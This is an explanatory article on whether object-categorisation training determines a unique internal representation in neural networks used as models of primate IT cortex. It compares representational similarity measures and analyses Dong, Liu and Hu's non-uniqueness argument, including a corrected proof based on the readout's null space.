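# Does training a network only to categorise objects determine a unique internal representation?

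## Networks trained to categorise objects, and the question of uniqueness

A deep neural network is a computer program made of layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number. With enough correctly labelled photographs, engineers can adjust the weights until the network also names new photographs correctly. The layers between the image and the name are called hidden layers. Training determines what their units respond to, without anyone specifying it.

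Since about 2014, neuroscientists have compared these hidden layers with recordings from the visual areas of monkey and human brains, and found enough resemblance to use the networks as models of those areas. This practice assumes that learning to categorise objects forces the hidden layers into one particular form. That is hard to establish, and many different forms might work equally well.

### From pixels to a category

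For example, *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex* (Dong, Liu and Hu, 2020) uses a small network that sorts colour images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten categories. Each pixel has three colour values, so the input is 3,072 numbers. The first three layers are convolutional. Each unit in these layers takes a weighted sum over a five-by-five patch of the layer below. Units across the whole image share the same weights, so a filter suited to a certain edge responds to that edge wherever it appears. Each sum then passes through a fixed nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. Without this function, the whole stack would amount to a single weighted sum. After each convolutional layer, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

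The next layer has 64 units, each of which takes input from every unit in the layer below. It is the last hidden layer, usually called the penultimate layer because only the output layer follows it. For each image, its units produce 64 numbers, called activations. A layer's representation of a set of images consists of the activations of all its units for every image in the set.

The final step, the readout, is linear. If $h$ stands for the 64 activations, the readout computes

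$$z = Wh + b,$$

where $W$ is a table of 640 weights and $b$ a list of ten constants, the biases. The result $z$ contains ten raw scores, one for each category, known as logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

For example, with only three categories (cat, dog and car) and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the category with the largest probability, here "cat". This is also the category with the largest logit, because softmax keeps the order of the logits.

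Networks of practical interest are far larger. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described a network with 60 million adjustable parameters and 500,000 units, ending in a softmax over 1,000 categories. They trained it on 1.3 million labelled photographs.

### What training optimises

The weights start out as random numbers, which a computer generates from a single number called the seed. Training then lowers a loss, a measure of how badly the network is doing. For classifiers the usual loss is the cross-entropy. For one image it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled category, and for a training set of $n$ images it is the average:

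$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(\text{label}_i \mid \text{image}_i).$$

In the example above, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a car. A training algorithm works out, for each weight in every layer, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times on successive batches of images. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, typically a small constant times the sum of their squares, which is a form of regularisation. The loss plus this penalty is called a regularised loss.

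Accuracy is the share of images, normally images kept out of training, for which the network's answer matches the label. The 2012 network had an error rate of 39.7 per cent on test images, so its accuracy was 60.3 per cent. People care about accuracy, but the training algorithm cannot easily work on it directly. A tiny change in a weight usually changes no answers, so accuracy stays flat and then jumps, which gives no indication of which way to adjust the weights. The algorithm works on cross-entropy instead because it changes smoothly.

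A network trained only to categorise objects has category labels as its only target. Its loss includes no brain data, no term for what the hidden units should do, and no term for reporting an object's position or size. The number of layers, the training photographs, the regularisation penalty and the random seed may still affect the hidden layers.

### Goal-driven modelling of the visual brain

Inferior temporal (IT) cortex is a late visual area in primates whose responses support object recognition. For a long time, no model could predict with much accuracy how IT neurons would respond to an arbitrary image. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) looked for networks that categorise well, without fitting them to neural data, and then compared those networks with neurons.

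Two macaques viewed 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, including faces, chairs and boats, in varied positions, sizes and poses against unrelated backgrounds. Electrodes recorded the responses at 168 sites in IT. For each site, the researchers used linear regression to find the weighted sum of a network's units that best matched the site's responses to some of the images. They then tested that weighted sum on images not used in the fit. The score was the share of variance in the site's responses that the prediction explained, corrected for the site's trial-to-trial variability.

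Across thousands of candidate networks, those that categorised better also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among randomly chosen candidates and 0.78 among candidates from a search for good categorisation. Yamins and colleagues then searched a family of deeper networks, using images with entirely different objects and categories, and found a four-layer network with 1,250 units at the top. The top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model in the comparison.

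The study's "penultimate layer" is the third of four, and it best predicted V4, the area that supplies IT with most of its cortical input. The top layer predicted IT. Linear classifiers took the categories from its 1,250 units, so it corresponds to the penultimate layer of an ordinary classifier. The network came from a search over designs scored on categorisation, rather than from adjusting every weight by gradient steps on a cross-entropy loss. Work with networks trained by gradient steps followed within months. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 model representations with IT, and the best match came from a network trained in this way on over a million category-labelled images.

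This general approach is now called goal-driven modelling. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, describe it as optimising a network end to end for a cognitive goal, or for a proxy that needs no labels, and then testing how closely its internal activations match brain data. Categorisation was the first prominent goal and is still the simplest to reason about.

One control in the 2014 study bears directly on uniqueness. Yamins and colleagues also tried to predict IT from a hypothetical observer that knew every image's category. This observer predicted IT better than chance but clearly worse than the network did. The network's success therefore rested partly on differences among images *within* a category. The labels do not specify those differences, so it is important to know what determined them.

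### The question as Dong, Liu and Hu put it

Dong, Liu and Hu (2019) summarised the goal-driven approach in their preprint *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex*. In their summary, researchers train a network only to categorise objects, and the activations of its penultimate layer then predict IT responses to other images. A footnote limits this claim to rapid recognition, which the approach treats as a largely one-way flow of signals from layer to layer. Dong and colleagues then asked whether, for a given set of images, there is a unique pattern of penultimate-layer activations that one can obtain "by only optimizing the object categorization performance".

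If categorisation allowed only one representation, any system that categorises well would have to share it, and the demands of the task would largely explain why inferior temporal (IT) cortex responds as it does. If categorisation allows many representations, a network that resembles IT owes the resemblance to something besides the task, perhaps its architecture, its training images, or the researchers' selection among candidates. The network could still predict neural responses very well, but the demands of the task would explain less about why IT responds as it does.

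Dong and colleagues answered that the representation need not be unique. Yamins and Nayebi, however, argue that hard tasks have few structurally distinct solutions. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) starts from the opposite concern, that networks computing the same function may differ radically inside, which would confound attempts to infer a neuron's function from its activity.

### Five questions in one

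Part of the disagreement comes from the word "optimizing", which can mean several things. At least five different facts about a network might be what fixes its representation:

- (a) its accuracy, or its decisions image by image;
- (b) the probabilities it gives to all the categories, for the images in question;
- (c) its whole input–output function, meaning its output for every possible input;
- (d) the fact that its weights minimise a regularised loss;
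- (e) the procedure that trained it, including the starting weights and the stopping point.

Networks with the same accuracy can make different errors. Two networks that are each 90 per cent accurate on 10,000 images make 1,000 errors apiece, and those may be on the same 1,000 images or have no images in common. Dong and colleagues observe that similar accuracy in their own pairs of networks did not mean that both networks gave each image the same label.

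Networks that make the same decisions can still assign different probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) analyses a standard adjustment called temperature scaling, which multiplies all the logits by one positive number. Doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0 raises the probability of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing any decision. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the probabilities of modern networks had become less trustworthy even as their classification errors fell.

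The step from probabilities to the whole function matters because neuroscientists rarely test networks on the photographs used to train them. The 2014 test images showed objects from categories that were not used in the search for the network. Two networks could give identical probabilities for every photograph in a collection but different ones for a drawing, or for a rendered chair in front of a forest.

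Two networks that compute the same function assign the same probabilities on any set of images, and networks that assign the same probabilities make the same decisions, but neither converse holds. So if two networks compute the same function with different representations, matching probabilities or decisions cannot determine the representation either. If two networks are known only to make the same decisions with different representations, the difference might disappear once their probabilities also had to match. A proof that matching probabilities determine the representation would also show that computing the same function does, but it would not apply to two networks known only to be equally accurate.

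Two networks can have the same loss but assign different probabilities, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the labelled category. For a picture of a cat, both might give 0.98 to "cat", while one puts nearly all of the remaining 0.02 on "dog" and the other on "car". Without a penalty on the weights, the loss may also have no minimum. Softmax never gives a category a probability of exactly one, so a network that gets every training image right can always lower its loss slightly by enlarging its logits. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) therefore treat networks with exactly equal probabilities separately from networks whose loss is only close to the lowest possible.

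Penalising large weights changes which networks count as solutions, because the loss then depends on the weights as well as the outputs. Take a hidden unit with one incoming weight and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, and a nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one leaves the network's output the same for every input. But the sum of the squared weights rises from 2 to 4.25, so at most one of the two versions can minimise the regularised loss. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use this difference to analyse simple two-layer networks. They first describe all the weights that solve a task, then ask which of those solutions also keep the weights, or the hidden activations, small.

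Braun and colleagues' analysis applies however the weights were produced, so it doesn't show which solutions training will find. A training run starts from particular initial weights and usually stops short of an exact minimum. Training may reach only a small set of similar solutions, in which case a proof that others exist would matter little in practice. Runs may also end at different points even when the exact minimum is unique. Braun and colleagues caution that the absence of inferior minima does not guarantee that gradient-based training converges.

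Training a network twice with the same seed, image order and arithmetic produces the same network, but this kind of uniqueness doesn't help neuroscientists, since no brain shares a network's seed. It is more useful to know how much the representation varies across seeds. Dong and colleagues thought a theoretical proof was impossible for networks that share an architecture and differ only in their starting weights, and ran experiments instead.

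All five questions also depend on what "the same representation" means. Swapping two units in the penultimate layer, along with their weights, changes only the order of the activations, and few people would call the result a different representation. Dong and colleagues use a much looser criterion, counting two representations as the same whenever a linear transformation relates them.

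## When two representations count as the same

Dong, Liu and Hu chose linear equivalence, the loosest relation in common use. Two networks' representations can count as the same under it and still differ under a stricter relation.

It helps to write a representation as a table $X$ with one row for each stimulus and one column for each unit. A row is the whole layer's response to one image. A column holds one unit's responses to all the images, which neuroscientists call the unit's tuning. Separately trained networks almost never produce identical tables, so hardly anything is unique in the strictest sense. The looser relations each ignore some kinds of change:

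| Changes ignored | Single-unit tuning | Distances between stimuli | What a linear readout can extract | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | same | same | same | direct comparison |
| Reordering and rescaling units | same, apart from scale | same only if no unit changes scale | same | unit matching |
| Rotation | can differ | same | same | RSA, linear CKA |
| Any invertible linear map | can differ | can differ | same | linear predictivity, CCA |

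### What each relation keeps, and how to measure it

Reordering units or rescaling their responses does not change what each unit prefers, so a unit that responds most to faces still does. Yamins and Nayebi call agreement up to these changes strong alignment, and agreement up to a linear map weak alignment. To measure strong alignment, researchers pair units across the two networks so that their responses are as close as possible, then average the correlation over the pairs. Layers often differ in size, so *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called soft matching, which can split one unit's match among several partners.

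A rotation turns the whole cloud of responses without changing its shape. Suppose one unit responds to faces and another to chairs. After a rotation of 45 degrees, one of the new units responds equally to both, while the other responds positively to chairs and negatively to faces. Neither has the old tuning, yet every pair of stimuli is as far apart as before. (In this literature "rotation" usually covers reflections too, and most measures also ignore a shift of the whole cloud or a common change of scale.)

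Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works on those distances. For each network, it collects the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The score is the correlation between the two RDMs. Since the units drop out of the comparison, nobody has to decide which unit in a network corresponds to which neuron. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each unit's mean and then uses dot products instead of distances:

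$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams points out that people routinely treat RSA and CKA as separate tools, although the two are formally equivalent once RSA includes the centring step.

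An invertible linear map can stretch and shear the cloud of activations as well as rotate it. If activations $h$ become $h' = Ah + c$, with $A$ invertible, a readout with weights $WA^{-1}$ and biases $b - WA^{-1}c$ gives exactly the same logits from $h'$ as $W$ and $b$ gave from $h$. Linear readouts can therefore extract the same information from both representations.

Two measures correspond to this relation, linear predictivity and canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Linear predictivity is the regression score that neuroscientists use to compare networks with neurons. CCA finds a weighted sum of units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the stimuli. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The CCA score is the average of these correlations.

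### Stretching one axis

A network with two units might respond to three stimuli with activities (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The second and third stimuli are then each at distance 1 from the first and 1.41 from each other. If another network has the same two units, except that the first is three times as active, its responses are (0,0), (3,0) and (0,1). The second and third stimuli are no longer equally far from the first, because their distances from it are now 3 and 1, and they are 3.16 from each other.

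A readout can undo the stretch by dividing one weight by three. If the first network computes a logit as $6h_1 + 2h_2$, the second gets the same logit from $2h_1 + 2h_2$, because its $h_1$ is three times as large. The two networks are linearly equivalent and produce the same outputs, but their RDMs differ. Braun and colleagues give the general rule for two-layer linear networks, which is that any invertible change to the hidden layer preserves the input–output function if the readout applies the inverse.

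Regression, CCA and the correlation between matched units all give this pair a perfect score of 1. But linear CKA gives 0.85, and the correlation between the two RDMs is only 0.56.

The example also shows that the relations in the table cannot all be ranked from strictest to loosest. The stretch rescales a single unit, so the two networks are the same up to reordering and rescaling but not up to rotation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that a measure that ignores both rotations and the rescaling of single units must ignore every invertible linear map. This is because any such map amounts to a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation.

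*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) compares two separately trained copies of an image network, ResNet-18, under three sets of allowed changes. After the best possible alignment, the remaining mismatch, as a fraction of the representation's diameter, was 0.382 when units could change only order and sign, 0.206 with a rotation and a common change of scale, and 0.175 with any linear map. Each set includes the previous one, because the first does not let units change size. For that pair, rotation and common scaling removed nearly half of the mismatch, and allowing any linear map removed only a little more.

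Every other change in the table is a special case of an invertible linear map. If no such map relates two representations, they also differ under every stricter relation, so Dong and colleagues' loose criterion made non-uniqueness harder to demonstrate. The same looseness weakens proofs of uniqueness, because a representation can be unique up to a linear map while its tuning and distances remain undetermined.

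### Two traps in linear scores

Linear predictivity can hold in only one direction. Adding a fourth stimulus at (1,1) to the original three makes the responses form a square. The two-unit network then perfectly predicts a network that has only the first unit. In the other direction, the one-unit network explains all the variance in the first unit and none in the second, which is half of the total. According to The Transmitter's essay, a high regression score means that one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, whereas a high geometric score means that both organise it in the same way.

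Neuroscientists usually use regression to predict brain responses from network activations, as Yamins and colleagues did in 2014, so a network with a perfect score could still contain a great deal that IT cortex lacks. Averaging this score with the score for the reverse direction helps only to a limited extent. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* that trained networks predicted the activations of untrained ones with high scores even after such averaging.

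Another mistake is to test for linear equivalence on too few stimuli, as in the three-stimulus example. A linear map with a shift can carry any triangle onto any other, so all two-unit representations of three stimuli are linearly equivalent unless one of them puts the three points on a line. A fourth stimulus can reveal a difference. The map that fits the first three sends the fourth from (1,1) to (3,1), and if the second network puts that stimulus anywhere else, the two representations are not linearly equivalent.

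Kornblith and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, a measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation whose response patterns are linearly independent. This happens easily in practice. Wu and colleagues compared regions of the human visual cortex using brain scans of responses to 1,000 photographs. They left out the CCA measures because having so many voxels (the small volumes that a scanner records) relative to photographs inflated the scores.

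The remedy is to fit the map on some stimuli and score it on others, as the 2014 study did. Even then, the result applies only to stimuli like those in the test. Distance-based measures have a milder version of the problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the standard CKA estimator can inflate scores when there are few stimuli, and describes an unbiased alternative.

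### Agreement between runs and recovery of hidden causes

Even perfect agreement between networks would leave open what they agree on. Nelson and colleagues separate two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. A model is statistically identifiable if training it again yields the same representation, up to a stated kind of change. Formally, take any two settings of the weights that minimise the expected loss, and call their representation functions $f$ and $f'$. There must be an allowed transformation $h$, such as a rotation, for which

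$$\lVert f - h \circ f' \rVert \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance and the norm takes, in effect, the largest gap over all inputs. Structural identifiability replaces the second network with the truth: up to an allowed transformation, $f$ must match the hidden causes $u$ that produced the data.

If a computer program draws images from an object's position and size, structural identifiability would mean that every trained network recovers position and size. Some ambiguity would remain, because the images don't determine whether a unit for horizontal position should measure from the left or from the right. Networks that all recover the same causes also agree with each other, so structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability.

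Networks can represent their data in the same way without recovering its hidden causes. If every cow in the training photographs stood on grass, all the networks might represent grass in the same way and none might represent cows. To infer recovery from agreement, Nelson and colleagues have to add assumptions about the world, including that the hidden causes are statistically independent and that the process that turns them into data roughly preserves distances.

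Whether categorisation determines a unique representation is a question about statistical identifiability. If it does, a neuroscientist would know that a network's resemblance to inferior temporal cortex (IT) did not depend on the random seed used in training. But uniqueness would not show that the network, or IT, represents an object's true position or pose.

### Which differences should a measure ignore?

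The argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps is that the next layer can always undo them, so they do not seem to change how the network works. Kornblith and colleagues object that some of these maps change how the network learns. Gradient descent makes progress first along the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most, so stretching an axis alters the course of training, although rotating the activations does not if the starting weights have no preferred direction. They also argue that distances between hidden activations carry useful information, because retrained networks tend to share their directions of largest variance and image-generation methods that rely on these distances work well.

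"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested several similarity measures on ten copies of a ten-layer network, trained from different starting weights. Each measure was used to find, for each layer in one copy, the most similar layer in another. The most similar layer was the corresponding one 99.3 per cent of the time with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), 45.4 per cent with regression, and between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent with the variants of canonical correlation analysis (CCA).

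This is good evidence that CKA is better at finding corresponding layers in networks of that type. It is less decisive against CCA in general, because in the Transformers tested, whose layers all had equal width, every measure passed the test and one version of CCA did slightly better than most. Using CKA to test for uniqueness is also somewhat circular. Kornblith and colleagues favour CKA partly because it fits the intuition that networks trained from different starting weights should be similar. If that expectation helped to select the measure, a high CKA between retrained networks is weaker evidence that they are alike.

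Nielsen and colleagues, drawing on identifiability theory, hold instead that a measure should ignore exactly those changes that leave the model's output probabilities the same. For the penultimate layer of a classifier, under suitable conditions, these changes are certain invertible linear maps, with matching changes to the readout. They call the choice of measure an open question and do not claim that theirs is the right one.

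The two sides are partly answering different questions. The identifiability standard seems natural for studying what a network's outputs determine, because stretching the representation doesn't change the outputs if the readout undoes the stretch. But if the question is whether training tends to produce the same representation, or whether a network arranges stimuli as IT does, ignoring distances discards much of the relevant information.

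Bo and colleagues tried to use behaviour to choose between measures. They compared 19 vision networks on 20 sets of images, and tested whether networks that a measure rates as similar also make similar decisions. The representational measures agreed with each other only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.58, against 0.85 among measures of behaviour. Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, matched behaviour best, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation was 0.66 for CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear predictivity and 0.22 for CCA.

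This criterion is an awkward guide to uniqueness because it favours measures that rate networks as similar when they behave similarly, and the dispute is over whether similar behaviour requires similar representations. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that large networks can compute similar functions in different ways, so they do not expect a perfect match between behavioural and representational similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports experiments in which networks with very similar representations nearly always had similar accuracy, but networks with similar accuracy often had dissimilar representations.

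Wu and colleagues asked instead which measures can distinguish families of networks, where a family shares an architecture and a style of training. Their score, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread. Across 35 networks, d′ fell as the permitted mapping became looser, from 3.59 for soft matching to 2.96 for Procrustes and 2.09 for linear predictivity. RSA, which fits no mapping, reached 3.95. Different families may share their linearly readable information and differ mainly in geometry and tuning, or a flexible mapping may hide other differences. Wu and colleagues leave this open, and the scores alone are not enough to settle it.

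The choice of measure also affects which networks look most like the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites work by Soni and colleagues (2024) in which different measures ranked models inconsistently. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes comparing a network with a brain using the same kinds of mapping that relate one animal's responses to another's. Williams recommends reporting several measures, since each captures a different aspect of similarity. Yamins and Nayebi expect the choice to matter much less when the task is hard enough and the networks have no spare units. They argue that, under those conditions, representations that agree up to a linear map must also agree unit by unit.

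## Equal accuracy and the argument for non-uniqueness

The case against uniqueness started with retrained networks. Dong, Wang and Hu (2018), in a commentary on *Using goal-driven deep learning models to understand sensory cortex*, pointed to four copies of the 2012 ImageNet network that differed only in their starting weights. The copies had almost the same accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent, but other researchers had found that they shared only some of their features. Two years later Dong, Liu and Hu tried to prove in general that two networks can have exactly the same accuracy even though no linear map relates their penultimate layers. Their proof has a gap, but the conclusion is right, and a simpler argument gives a stronger version.

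### Three propositions

Dong and colleagues use an all-or-nothing criterion, linear equivalence. If the best linear map between two representations leaves even one per cent of the variance unexplained, the two count as different.

Proposition 1 concerns the logits. Applying any strictly increasing nonlinear function $f$ to every logit keeps the largest logit largest, so the network still chooses the same category. For example, cubing turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and car into 8, 1 and 0. The network still answers "cat", though the probability of "cat" rises from 0.67 to 0.999.

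Engineers rely on the same fact when they correct the probabilities of a finished network. *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (2026) points out that a correction that preserves the order of the logits can be added to a deployed classifier without retesting its accuracy. The change to one logit can depend on the others. *Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) characterises all continuous corrections that preserve the order. In effect, they sort the logits, set new gaps between neighbours (leaving ties as ties), and return the results to their original positions.

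Preserving the network's decisions requires even less than this. Dong and colleagues remark that only the largest logit matters, and that $f$ could even change from one image to the next. Logits of 2, −5 and 1 also give "cat", although the runner-up is now "car" instead of "dog". A looser measure of accuracy counts an answer as right if the label's logit is among the $K$ largest, so only the membership of the top $K$ has to stay the same.

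Dong and colleagues add that the old and new logits cannot be linearly related, because $f$ is nonlinear. This holds only if the stimuli are varied enough. Suppose that every logit is 10 for images of its own category and 0 for all others. Cubing the logits gives 1,000 and 0, and so does multiplying them by 100, so the old and new logits are linearly related on those stimuli.

Proposition 2 carries the argument down to the penultimate layer. Let networks A and B have penultimate activations $h_A$ and $h_B$, and logits

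$$z_A = W_A h_A + b_A, \qquad z_B = W_B h_B + b_B.$$

Both networks have more penultimate units than categories, which Dong and colleagues note is the usual case. Suppose that B's logits are $f$ of A's, so that the two networks always choose the same category. The proposition is that no linear transformation can then relate $h_A$ to $h_B$. To prove it, Dong and colleagues work backwards from the logits, using a matrix called the pseudo-inverse, written $W^{+}$:

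$$h_A = W_A^{+}(z_A - b_A), \qquad h_B = W_B^{+}(z_B - b_B).$$

If these equations hold, each penultimate layer is a linear function of its own logits. The two sets of logits are nonlinearly related, so the two penultimate layers must be as well.

Proposition 3 is the claim that a network like B exists. Its penultimate layer has to compute $W_B^{+}(f(z_A) - b_B)$, which is a function of the image. By the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. A close enough approximation reproduces A's decisions on any finite set of images without ties, because the error is too small to close the gap between the two largest logits. Over all possible images, though, some will lie so near the border between two categories that a tiny error changes the decision.

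Dong and colleagues cite a theorem that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can assign any chosen number to each of $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For 60,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, this comes to 123,072 weights for each penultimate unit. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves a result of this kind and extends it to deeper, narrower networks. As Dong and colleagues acknowledge, a network built this way may only have memorised its images. It could fail on new ones.

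That would make B a poor alternative to A as a model of vision, but the problem is easy to avoid if B can be deeper than A. B can contain all of A, including the logits, as its early layers, followed by a few more layers that compute $f$ and apply the pseudo-inverse. Only $f$, a function of one variable, then needs approximating, and B does as well as A on new photographs.

### The gap in Proposition 2

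The pseudo-inverse cannot recover information that the readout discards. Suppose a layer has two units and the readout uses only the first. If the activations are 3 and 5, the logit is 3. From that logit, the pseudo-inverse gives activations of 3 and 0, because it always returns the smallest pattern that would produce the logit.

In general it returns only the part of the activity that lies in the row space of the readout, meaning the patterns formed by adding multiples of the readout's rows of weights. The rest of the activity lies in the null space, at right angles to the row space, and has no effect on any logit. The equations in the proof therefore hold only if a layer's activity stays in the row space, which Dong and colleagues do not assume. They remark that the inverse is not unique but that the equalities "can be strictly met". But the pseudo-inverse is unique, and the equalities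 fail whenever there is activity in the null space.

A small network shows that the proposition itself is false as stated, and not only its proof. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be two quantities that the early layers compute from the image, and let the penultimate layer have four units with activations

$$h = (u_1,\; u_2,\; u_1^3,\; u_2^3).$$

Network A's readout uses the first two units of the penultimate layer as its logits for two categories. Network B has the same penultimate layer, but its readout uses the last two units, which are the cubes of the first two. Cubing is nonlinear and always increasing, and there are more units than categories, so the networks satisfy every condition of Proposition 2 even though their representations are identical.

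For instance, if an image gives $u_1 = 2$ and $u_2 = 1$, both networks have penultimate activations of (2, 1, 8, 1). A's logits are 2 and 1, so it gives the first category a probability of 0.73. B's logits are 8 and 1, so it gives the same category a probability of 0.999. The pseudo-inverse reconstructs the activations as (2, 1, 0, 0) from A's logits and (0, 0, 8, 1) from B's. Across many images these two reconstructions are nonlinearly related, but neither is the layer's actual activity.

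The proposition holds if we add the premise that at least one of the two networks keeps its activity in the row space. Suppose that B does, and that an invertible linear map relates the two layers. Then $h_B$ is a linear function of B's logits, $h_A$ is a linear function of $h_B$, and A's logits are a linear function of $h_A$. A's logits would therefore be a linear function of B's, which is impossible on varied stimuli if $f$ is nonlinear. The premise holds automatically when a layer has exactly as many units as there are categories and the readout is invertible, but Proposition 2 is explicitly about layers with more units than that.

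The network that Dong and colleagues construct for Proposition 3 satisfies the premise because they define its penultimate layer by a pseudo-inverse, so no invertible linear map can turn its representation into A's. A linear map in one direction may still exist. For example, if A has the four units above and B's activations are $u_1^3$, $u_2^3$, 0 and 0, a linear regression predicts B perfectly from A but not A from B. Dong and colleagues require only "a linear transformation" in their definition and don't specify whether it must be invertible.

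The premise looks doubtful for ordinary trained networks. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests several scores for detecting images unlike anything in a classifier's training set. One score divides the length of the row-space part of the penultimate activity by the length of the whole. If all activity stayed in the row space, this ratio would be 1 for every image and could not distinguish between them. But in a large network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the ratio would correctly rank a photograph of a texture against an ordinary ImageNet image 95.5 per cent of the time.

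### A simpler argument from the null space

There is a more direct way to the conclusion, which needs neither the function $f$ nor an inverse. Let $n$ be a direction in the null space of the readout, so that $Wn = 0$, and let $g$ be any function of the image $I$. Now replace the penultimate activity $h(I)$ with $h(I) + g(I)\,n$. The logits become

$$W\big(h(I) + g(I)\,n\big) + b = Wh(I) + b + g(I)\,Wn = Wh(I) + b,$$

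which is what they were before. This is true of every possible image, so the decisions, the probabilities and the cross-entropy loss all stay the same too.

Two penultimate units could each add their activity to the logit for "cat" and have no influence on any other category. Activations of 3 and 1 would then contribute 4 to the logit, as would 2 and 2, or 0 and 4. The split could depend on where the cat is in the picture, or on the colour of the sofa it is lying on. The category labels do not favour one split over another.

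By Dong and colleagues' criterion, the new representation differs from the old one whenever $g$ is not a linear function of the old activations plus a constant. If such a function took $h$ to $h + gn$, subtracting $h$ would leave $gn$ as a linear function of $h$ plus a constant too. The old layer might still be linearly predictable from the new one. To prevent linear prediction in both directions, one can give each of two networks its own function, chosen so that neither function is linearly predictable from the other network's layer.

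The argument requires the readout to have a null space, which it always does when there are more units than categories. The earlier layers must be able to compute $g$ in addition to everything they computed before. There must also be enough stimuli, because with few of them almost any $g$ is a linear function of the activations. A suitable $g$ always exists when there are at least two more stimuli than units.

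Many networks also use rectified linear units (ReLU), whose activations cannot be negative. In the example of the two cat units, either unit's activity can therefore fall only to zero. More generally, one can add the same constant to every unit's activation and cancel its effect by adjusting the readout's biases. If $g$ is bounded, a large enough constant lets it vary in both directions without pushing any unit below zero.

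This argument proves more than Dong and colleagues set out to prove. Their networks A and B share only their decisions, whereas the null-space change keeps the whole input–output function fixed, and the penultimate layer as a whole can still change.

The argument also works without changing the architecture. If a network can solve the task without one of its penultimate-layer units, that unit's outgoing weights can be set to zero and its incoming weights can take any values. Each choice of incoming weights gives the layer different responses but leaves the output unchanged. Dong and colleagues' view that no proof is possible within one architecture is fair if the aim is to prove that two training runs *will* reach different solutions, but it is much easier to prove that different solutions exist.

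Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, had already used the algebra of the null space to explain why a classifier can be confident about an image that looks nothing like its training data. They then trained small classifiers on between two and nine of the CIFAR-10 categories, using features from a larger network as input. An extra term in the loss favoured activity lying in the null spaces of the layers' weights. Average accuracy was nearly identical with and without this term. They did not compare the resulting representations, so the experiment shows only that the extra term was compatible with good accuracy.

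Cubing the logits changes the format of the information but loses none of it, since anyone who knows the cubed logits can work out the originals. Adding activity in the null space, for example by dividing activity between two cat units according to position, can add information that the layer did not have before. This distinction bears on what should count as a different representation, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* offers definitions that separate the two cases. It counts two representations as functionally similar for a task if neither adds information about the right answer beyond what the other provides, and as representationally similar if neither adds information about the whole input beyond what the other provides.

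By this standard, a set of logits and their cubes are the same representation, although they are different by Dong and colleagues' criterion. If only one of two layers carries the cat's position, the layers are different by both criteria. The paper proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task with a definite answer for each input. It also proves that the reverse does not hold, because networks can discard different details that the task doesn't need. A further proof shows that functional similarity on a fine-grained task carries over to any coarser version of it. For example, two layers with the same information about dog breeds must have the same information about whether the animal is a dog, but the latter can be true of layers with different information about breeds.

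Dong and colleagues concede that their results "will no longer hold" if the final classifier is nonlinear, or if a nonlinear step comes between the penultimate layer and a linear classifier. They cite a study of face cells that used a third-order polynomial there. They don't think this is a serious problem, because earlier work showed that a linear classifier can reliably decode the responses of monkey IT neurons.

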